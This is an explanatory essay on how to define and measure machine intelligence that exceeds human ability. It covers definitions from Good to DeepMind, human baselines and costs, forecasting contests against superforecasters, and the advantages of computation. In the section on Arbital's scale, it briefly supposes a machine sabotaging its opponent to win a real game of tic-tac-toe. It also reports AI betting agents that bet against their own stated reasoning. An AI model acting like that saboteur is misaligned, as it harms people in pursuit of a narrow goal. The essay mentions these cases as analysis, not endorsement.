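# What "smarter than humans" could mean

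## What is being compared when a machine is called smarter than humans?

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds human intellect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a more modest idea, is AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people do. Researchers do not agree on a threshold for either term, as the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2026) noted while covering a dispute over whether superintelligence already exists.

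On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The communities around the proof-checking language Lean soon verified the proof (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 22 November Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X, as quoted by the newspaper Mint: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical stage at which AI far surpasses human abilities and speeds up technology by itself. Musk named no model that had reached this level and offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista points out in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

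Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a longer argument the same day that superintelligence "is arriving". In a passage quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he held that models are kept from greatly surpassing people in every field by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and no longer by a lack of intelligence. He reached this view by comparing how hard different problems are. According to Hindustan Times, Wang took an AI's top score on a school mathematics contest in late 2024 as a sign that machines had passed the raw cognitive demands of everyday engineering and business. He reasoned that the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the central problems of nearly every other field, and concluded that raw intelligence had stopped being the bottleneck in those fields too. Wang meant the post as a warning,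 and after the backlash he added that "this path is not inevitable", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Musk within hours. He asked, in effect, why nobody has level-5 self-driving cars, which need no human driver in any conditions, if superintelligence exists. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while Musk's company has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and called the result "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Readers of the post objected that the 17-year-old had trained for 17 years, and that self-driving cars better than human drivers already carry paying customers.

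The definition of "superintelligence" also matters for law. Members of the US Congress support a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, which would limit the development of superintelligent systems (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Courts and regulators could hardly enforce that limit without a way to recognise the systems it covers.

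### Quantity, people and tasks

A claim that a machine is "smarter than humans" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is being compared, which humans, and which tasks. Musk specified none of them. Wang compares the raw intelligence of models, which he infers from the difficulty of the problems they solve, with that of the best humans in the world across nearly every field. LeCun compares machines with teenagers and children at physical skills, and he considers both how well the machine drives and how much practice it needed to learn. The reader who mentioned cars with paying customers was disputing how well machines drive, and the reader who mentioned 17 years of training was disputing the count of practice hours.

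So the posts barely address each other's claims. LeCun's examples do not bear on what Claude achieved in mathematics, and a proof in number theory does not help a car drive safely in snow. The two men disagree about what unsolved tasks are evidence of. Wang would presumably say that AI already has the intelligence for driving and housework but lacks know-how and experimentation, while LeCun takes the same gaps as evidence that some of the intelligence is missing.

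"Smartness" can refer to at least six quantities. Accuracy is how close a system's predictions come to what happens, measured by a scoring rule. Computation is how much information a system can process, through speed, number of copies or memory. Knowledge is the stock of facts and methods a system can draw on. The quality of a world model is how well a system's internal representation lets it predict what would follow from different actions, including ones never tried. Task performance is how well a system reaches a specified goal, regardless of how it works internally. Social competence is skill at understanding, persuading and working with other people. A pocket calculator beats everyone at one kind of computation but has no social competence. In people the six tend to increase together, at least loosely, which is probably why one word is used for all of them.

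### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the first influential definition in 1965. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good compares the machine with individual humans across all intellectual activities, but he does not name the quantity being compared. He used the definition in an argument that is still central to much of the debate. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

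Good's argument requires much less than his definition does. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing machines would set off the same chain even if it wrote poor poetry. Wang's prediction that models will soon automate all of AI research follows Good's logic, and it could come true before any machine met Good's definition.

Most later writers adapt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect that far exceeds the most capable people "in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. "Practically" loosens Good's "all", and the listed fields rule out a machine that is only a superb calculator or theorem prover. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific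 community because he did not count them as intellects. He granted that they can do many things no individual can, but noted that they perform much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, separated two ways of being superior to humans. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain run at a higher clock speed; at a thousand times the normal rate, it could think a thousand times more thoughts in the same time. Strong superintelligence is better in kind. Speeding up a dog's brain would not make it equivalent to a human one, and some people suspect that an intellect could be superior to ours in the way that ours is superior to a dog's. Bostrom conceded that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

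Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the pair into three forms, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It can be improved by adding members or organising them better, and it works best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do, though it is not necessarily faster or better at the things they can do. Bostrom held that the forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is suited to, but share indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the others.

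Wang warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Whether that figure is plausible depends on what is a thousand times greater, and a thousandfold advantage has a plain meaning for only some forms of superintelligence. For speed, it is a ratio of clock rates. For a collective, it could be a head count, but results soon stop rising in proportion to head count. In the guide's example of finding a fact on the internet, one person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests no obvious way to multiply quality by a factor.

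In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide what intelligence does into prediction and steering. Prediction is saying what will happen. The mathematics of prediction is well established, and the book's online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that developers train AI systems by rewarding them according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Steering is bringing about a chosen outcome. Another part of the supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, gives the example of the chess program Stockfish 17. A human opponent can easily predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves without being equally good at chess.

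Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition combines two separate capacities, understanding and acting. If intelligence includes steering, then every sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent by definition, so the book assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic. The objection is sound against anyone who infers from good predictions that a system is an agent with goals. It is weaker against the definition itself, provided that prediction and steering are scored and reported separately. In the terms above, prediction is accuracy and steering is task performance. Neither part of the definition specifies which humans the machine is compared with.

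The most explicit proposal on that point comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They do not try to draw either line sharply. They treat intelligence as a continuum, measured by something like a theoretical score that averages performance over all computable tasks, and they need only a large distance between the two points. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since present models already are.

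AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, fail this test for ASI. They are narrow superhuman systems, because each outperforms all humans in one domain and cannot act competently outside it. General superintelligence means a system that clearly outperforms humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. How much LeCun's examples count depends on what "cognitive" covers. Under the DeepMind wording, which refers to domains of human activity, a machine that cannot drive in all conditions or tidy a kitchen has a gap in its abilities. Good's wording refers to "intellectual activities", and people disagree about whether driving is one.

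### A scale for one domain at a time

All these definitions involve surpassing people, but none of them includes a measure of how far. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of ideas about AI safety, gives a scale for performance within a single domain.

| Level | Performance within the domain |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others |
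| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible |

On this account, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because of games like tic-tac-toe, which a careful ten-year-old can already play perfectly. Such games have no headroom, meaning no gap between the best human performance and the best possible one, so even the best machine can only draw against a perfect player. A definition that required superhuman performance in every domain would therefore exclude every possible system. Arbital adds that a machine with a strong enough goal of winning a real game of tic-tac-toe might sabotage its opponent, because the real world has headroom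 even where the rules of the game have none.

A superintelligence must also be what Arbital calls efficient relative to humans, meaning that no person or group can predict how its estimates will be wrong or how its plans will fall short. It may be unable to say exactly how many hydrogen atoms the sun contains, but a human should not be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10% too low, because the machine will already have taken into account any reason the human has for thinking so. Similarly, if people can see a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one they expect it to follow, they should doubt their expectation.

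### Which humans, with what in their hands

The human baseline is the people a machine is compared with, together with their tools, time and budget. In chess, any choice of people gives the same answer, because the strongest programs reach about 3,700 on the Elo scale, while an average serious player rates about 1,500 and the best people a little over 2,800. In most work, the machine's level falls somewhere inside the human range, so the result depends on which people are chosen.

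The definitions above compare machines with different levels of human ability. DeepMind's yardstick for AGI is the median person. The next level is the competent expert. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and above it in none, would arguably already count as a form of superintelligence, since no human is at once a good surgeon, tax lawyer and structural engineer. Good used the best individual, as did Bostrom in his early work. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for ASI at a large expert collective, meaning the best that any well-coordinated group could achieve if it recruited from the entire human population, whether that took one genius or a team of the ideal size. They set it so high partly because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once, and it is unclear whether to count those copies as an individual or a group.

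The words "well-coordinated" matter a good deal, because real crowds of experts fall far short of their potential. In the discussion below the reading-group guide, one participant reported, from a private count based on four lists of discoveries, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Neither side had data that could separate the two explanations. If the first participant is right, the ideal collective is far stronger than any that has existed, and a machine could outdo all actual science while still falling short of the DeepMind bar.

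Every human baseline depends on the tools people have. A person with a library, a computer and a good education can do things the same person couldn't do without them, and the tools keep improving. A machine that surpasses people in one year may therefore only match them a few years later, when they have better equipment, possibly including the machine itself. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans with unlimited technology could match ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it to do the task, so nothing could ever be smarter than humans on that baseline.

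Their solution is to require that ASI reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using only the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. A group of 20,000, about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, would put in 200,000 years of skilled labour. The machine should also work about ten times faster, finishing within a year. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology keeps them from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. History gives this assumption some support, since real researchers who started with 2010 technology had not built one by 2020.

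Specifying the comparison this precisely makes it impossible to run. No one will assemble 20,000 experts for ten years and take away everything invented since 2010, so judges must estimate what such a group would have done. For the Riemann hypothesis, the 167 years in which mathematicians failed to prove it are a partial substitute. But they did not work on it as one coordinated group of tens of thousands, so we cannot tell from their failure what such a group would have managed.

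The comparison also depends on whether the machine works alone or with people. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof depended on months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. If so, a pair outdid all earlier mathematicians, and the fair comparison is with other pairs. Genewein and colleagues consider a definition based entirely on whether human help improves the system's performance: a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They set this "human obsolescence" standard aside for two reasons. It may be much harder to meet, because people could go on adding something to very powerful systems for a long time. It could also lead readers to conclude that people would have no role left,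 when people would still be needed to put such a system to uses they find worthwhile.

Cost is the part of the baseline most often left out, and the DeepMind definition specifies time but not cost. OpenAI's o3, the model whose contest score Wang cited as the earlier milestone, shows how much the comparison can depend on cost. In late 2024 o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles that most people find easy. Crowd workers on a paid online platform average about 64%. The puzzle sets may not have matched exactly, but the margin is wide, and o3 was plainly superhuman compared with the average crowd worker.

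o3 reached 87.5% by trying each puzzle 1,024 times and choosing the best answer, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. Paying a person to attempt one costs about $5. For the same money, an experimenter could pay 600 people to attempt the puzzle and take their most common answer, which is roughly how o3 chose among its own attempts. A crowd that large would probably do much better than its average member, since on most puzzles the right answer should attract more votes than any single wrong one. o3's score may well be lower than what humans could achieve at equal cost.

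That second verdict will not hold for long. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year since 2023. At those rates, a machine answer that costs $3,000 would cost less than a $5 human answer within three to four years, even if the machine's score and the people's ability stayed the same.

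## Does more accurate prediction make a machine smarter?

Accuracy is the easiest of the six quantities to measure. A person and a machine can each give a probability for the same event, and the outcome is known a few weeks or months later. Forecasting contests have therefore produced some of the cleanest comparisons between people and machines in 2026. They have not settled an older argument that the best human forecasters are already about as good as any forecaster can be.

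### The Brier score and its floor

A 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong if the event doesn't happen, so probabilities have to be scored over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

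Let p be the true chance of an event and f the forecast. With probability p the event happens and the forecaster pays (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the forecaster pays f². Weighting the two payments by their probabilities and rearranging gives:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can reduce only (f − p)², the penalty for misjudging the chance, which is zero when f equals p. Even a perfect forecaster can't reduce the other term, p(1 − p).

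If an event has a 70% chance of happening given the available information, the lowest expected Brier score (squared error) anyone can achieve is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A human who puts such events at 80%, or at 60%, averages 0.22, because being off by 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01. A superintelligence with the same information could beat this human by at most 0.01 on average, which would be hard to detect. On any single question the two scores differ by 0.05 to 0.15, sometimes in the human's favour, so it takes about 340 independent questions before the expected gap reaches two standard errors, and many contests have fewer.

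The floor also depends on the information a forecaster has. Suppose a set of events all look like 70% chances to the public, but half really have a 90% chance and half a 50% chance. A forecaster whose data distinguish the two groups has a floor of 0.09 on the first and 0.25 on the second, or 0.17 on average. The human who seemed to be 0.01 above the floor is 0.05 above this lower one, and closing the other 0.04 would take better data.

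Real prices behave the same way. On prediction markets, people bet on events, and a contract's price serves as a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared market prices on 3,175 questions at two moments ten days apart. Ten days of news improved the Brier score from 0.0843 to 0.0767, a gain nearly as large as the whole headroom in the first example.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

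Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters are the human baseline in ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which AI systems assign probabilities to future events.

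The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced a draw in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. Two submissions from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These values mean that the sample is too small, or the gap too narrow, to distinguish the systems from the superforecasters, but they do not prove that the two are equally accurate.

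ForecastBench has two types of question. Computers generate the dataset questions from time series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May 2026, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. These questions suit machines because much of the work is looking up figures and computing how often something has happened before. The market questions come from forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. In July Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these, the first time any AI had done so.

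The 39 superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts on 21 July 2024, when they answered one set of questions. Of the market questions in that set, 57 have since been resolved. The machines answer new questions every round, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty, which it measures on market questions by the market's own Brier score. Dominus reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 where the market scored 0.1003, an advantage of 0.0173. By August 2026, Cassi's advantage on its own questions was 0.0220. The difference between these advantages is much smaller than the uncertainty in either.

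Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work and teams consistently beat individuals. The company also doubts that the market questions test much judgement, since one example asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* makes the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are fair, but the first suggests that the comparison underrates people and the second that it underrates models.

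The number of entrants matters too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". New human forecasts would remove the most serious uncertainty. The institute has promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

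Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares machines with people who are forecasting now. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things like the price of Brent crude, earning more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. According to Hindustan Times, the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, and finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. An amateur's win over funded competitors suggests that extra spending adds little or that luck plays a large part in a single cup. The human entrants may not be the best forecasters in the world, and the questions run for only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at one of the startups, thinks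 human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, where nobody has yet been able to test machines rigorously.

A smaller contest on the same site meets most of these objections. In Metaculus's FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters chosen for their record compete as a team against a team of ten bots. The organisers choose the bots by their scores on separate questions, so a bot cannot join the team through lucky guesses on the questions that decide the match. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals in the spring 2026 edition had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, and the bots could not see their answers. To score a question, the organisers divide the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiply the natural logarithm of the result by 100. Zero means a draw, and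 a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the correct outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the gap was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that gap, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and adding weaker bots to the team lowered its score, to −12.08 when all 274 were included. This is the best available evidence that machines have caught up with strong human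 teams on questions that resolve within a few months, but it does not show that machines have overtaken them.

Human and AI forecasters differ more clearly in price and speed than in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

### Has anyone beaten the market price?

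On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see a recent market price before they answer, so they could look skilled by copying it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price in the prompt, they scored 68.1. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so these models did slightly worse than they would have by copying it.

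Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, both above the copying line. The human forecasters could also see the market price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus then tested each of 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

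The test is slightly harsher than its headline suggests because it compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, ten days later than the price the forecasters had seen. A forecast that fails to beat the later price may still add information. Dominus treats Cassi's uncorrected p-value as meaningful because the July announcement had already singled out Cassi. But Cassi was singled out for leading the same leaderboard, on many of the same questions, so the p-value overstates the evidence in its favor. The superforecasters' result avoids this problem because they were included regardless of their rank.

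A Financial Times test suggests the same about machines. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared an AI system's forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with those of the market and superforecasters. The AI was as accurate as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, their forecast stayed at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. That is a tiny gain on one decision, less than 0.01 on the Brier score if the market was at 92%, and a few such cases are weak evidence.

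### The ceiling argument

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted a limit to machine forecasting. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, where speed limits human players. In many other areas, they argue, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random, and people are already close to the limit. They therefore expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

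In terms of the Brier score, the claim is that p(1 − p), the floor on the expected score, accounts for nearly all of a good human's score and (f − p)² for very little. But a score gives only the sum of the two terms, and we can't separate them because an election happens once and nobody observes its true probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that we can only compare forecasters with one another. If the best humans and the best machines both score 0.08, the floor could be 0.079 or 0.04.

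*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that a plateau in human performance is poor evidence of a limit. People predicting the shapes of proteins stalled at about 40% accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90%. The paper argues that we cannot tell how random the world is from a position of lesser understanding. The point about plateaus is right, but proteins are a favorable example because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so the lowest possible error is close to zero. The result of next year's election, by contrast, depends on things that have not happened yet. Weather is a better comparison. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the lowest possible error rises with the length of the forecast, and forecasts become useless about 15 days out.

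The same essay says that forecasting progress is already proving Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. It cites a projection that machines would match superforecasters by mid-2027, and the ForecastBench result of July 2026 came about a year ahead of that. But the ceiling argument also implies parity, because if machines and people are both near the lowest achievable score, their scores should be nearly equal. The summer 2026 result fits that explanation well, but it fits equally well with machines passing the human level on their way to lower scores. The next few seasons of live contests should help to distinguish the two. A lasting, significant machine lead over professional teams would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, and several years of ties, while the same models improve at everything else, would count for them.

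Some evidence suggests that predictions could still become more accurate. Ordinary forecasters in the 2015 study were far from any limit, since superforecasters saw five times as far ahead, and superforecasters do better in teams than alone. Betting profits also suggest room for improvement. FutureSearch made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026 by betting where its AI disagreed with market prices. A developer at another startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the market where the developer bet. But with so many people betting, some of those with the highest returns will just have been lucky.

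Even a small improvement in the Brier score can be valuable. Suppose a market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens, and the true chance is 70%. The market's Brier score is, on average, only 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster who knows the true chance. Yet by betting, that forecaster would earn an average of 10 cents on every 60 staked, or about 17%.

### Errors that people can predict

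Comparing scores shows which forecaster does better on average, while efficiency, which Arbital requires of a superintelligence, depends on whether a human can correct the machine. Arbital calls the part that concerns estimates epistemic efficiency. A machine can have it and still be wrong often, and by a lot, as long as people cannot predict the direction of the error.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains efficiency through the stock market. Share prices move sharply, so in hindsight they were often wrong, but nobody using public information can reliably predict which large American company will rise or fall by 10% in the next month. It is sensible to doubt anyone who claims they can. Likewise, if you think an efficient machine's estimate is too low, you have probably missed something.

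A machine can be efficient in this sense only if it can consider every hypothesis that people can. Today's forecasting systems fall short of this. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, a builder of such systems, acknowledges that AI agents sometimes misapply probability, are too confident in their reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Some cannot read web pages that rely on certain kinds of code. A person who knows that a bot could not open the page with the official results can predict that its forecast will be too uncertain. The bot may still have a better average score than that person, so a machine can be more accurate than people without being efficient relative to them.

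In early summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The 5% forecast therefore got a Brier score of 0.9025, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One such miss doesn't show that the forecasters were bad, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. But top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which makes their error predictable.

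Some specialists nonetheless see no flaw in the method. They say progress in different parts of AI is correlated, so a run of misses may be one piece of bad luck counted many times. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies, which works for almost every other subject, fails for AI, and that reasoning from the steady growth of computing power would have done better. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who hopes to ask AI forecasters about the future of AI.

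A commenter on Arbital's page objects that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects of advanced AI but necessary for almost none of them. Economic value doesn't jump when people have no insights left to add, and a system that people can still correct on a few topics could replace most of their work. The objection is persuasive about the effects of AI, but efficiency is still the stricter test of whether a machine is smarter than humans at prediction, because it rules out the possibility that people know something the machine doesn't.

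### Is prediction the whole of intelligence?

Some theorists go further and treat prediction as the core of intelligence. Their ideal is a method for predicting a sequence of symbols that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. It takes every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions of the next symbol. After 01010101, nearly all the weight goes to 0, because the program "repeat 01" is very short. A program that prints four pairs and then switches to ones is longer, so it counts for little. No real machine can carry out the full method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever finish.

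Solomonoff's ideal ties prediction to compression. A predictor that gives the next symbol a probability of one half can encode it in one bit, while one that gives it one eighth needs three bits, so better predictions make shorter files. The number of bits depends on the logarithm of the probability, which developers also use to train language models. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* argues that training a model to predict the next piece of text across many tasks teaches it to update on evidence roughly as an ideal statistician would, although the model never searches through programs.

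Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have turned this view into a test called SuperARC. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes a superintelligence as a system that is "flawless at abstracting key features of data" and then at predicting whatever can be predicted. The test has language models find the rule behind short sequences, continue them, and work backwards from results to causes. Part of the skill is recognizing when there is no rule. A perfect predictor would reach the lowest possible expected Brier score for each sequence, which is zero for one produced by a short program and 0.25 for fair coin tosses.

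Some newer models did worse on this test than the versions they replaced. Zenil concludes that developers tune their models to look intelligent by human standards. Developers may instead have improved skills that the test doesn't measure. Newer systems were solving decades-old mathematical problems at the time of the interview, and within months one had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Zenil attributes such successes partly to combining the language model with symbolic tools, which use explicit rules and logic. If so, prediction alone did not produce them. *SuperARC* also sets an odd standard for comparing machines with humans, because it requires perfection. No human could meet that standard, and a system could fall short of it and still outperform everyone alive.

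According to *AGI imagined*, the paper behind SuperARC presents compression and prediction as necessary for comprehension, not as sufficient. That weaker claim is easier to defend. Predicting the next line of a correct proof requires working out what follows, so prediction can demand a great deal of understanding. But what a predictor learns depends on whom it predicts. The best predictor of a chess player rated 1,500 will foresee that player's blunders, and anyone who wants to win must use the same knowledge to choose different moves. Theories of ideal agents that build on Solomonoff's work therefore combine prediction with a reward and a rule for choosing actions.

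### What a good score leaves out

Brier scores depend on the questions someone chose to ask. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where almost any sensible forecaster does well. Brier scores also barely penalize errors about rare disasters. If the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a hundred and a forecaster says one in a thousand, the mistake adds only about 0.00008 to the expected penalty, though it could lead a government to neglect the danger. Choosing what to ask is also a skill, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that no benchmark measures it.

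People can seldom decide what to do from a probability alone. *Telling the Future* argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. That requires forecasting the results of different choices, and machines have done worse at this kind of forecasting.

A forecaster with good probabilities may still act on them badly. Stair AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on the 2026 football World Cup and logged their reasoning. Stair AI (2026) reports that the agents bet against the outcome their own reasoning most supported in 24% of cases. With the same forecasts and capital, about two thirds of them would have finished with more money if they had matched the size of their bets to their stated probabilities.

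## What does more computation add?

The best AI forecasters of 2026 only matched the best people, but one company's system needs ten minutes for a forecast that takes a human team a week. Its advantage is in computation, meaning speed, copies and memory. Developers can extend this advantage more easily than any other, because they can buy more chips. The gain depends on the task, and for some tasks simple arithmetic is enough to calculate it.

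### Speed, copies and memory

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers become more powerful.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | Longer chains of reasoning in the same time, or more of them side by side |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in view at once, and memorising large parts of the internet |
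| Independence from hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running |
| Lossless copying | Starting, stopping and restoring identical copies, memories included |
| Sharing of experience | Passing what one copy learns directly to the others |

Faster thinking alone only produces the same answer sooner. Around 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing devised a chess algorithm that no computer of the time could run, so a person had to work through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a computer of 2017 would need less than five milliseconds. That is at least 180,000 times faster, yet the program would still look only two moves ahead and choose the same moves. It would play better only if someone let it use the spare time to look more moves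 ahead.

Extra copies help when a task splits into parts. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Many copies can translate different files at once, and tests can show whether each file works. A chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last cannot be split, so a thousand copies finish it no sooner than one. For this reason, *Superintelligence 5* argues that a single fast system can do anything a comparable group of slower ones can, without having to communicate. Human groups benefit from their members' different knowledge, but copies of the same model may lack that variety, and one fast system could also try different approaches in turn. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such copies can achieve more together than separately.

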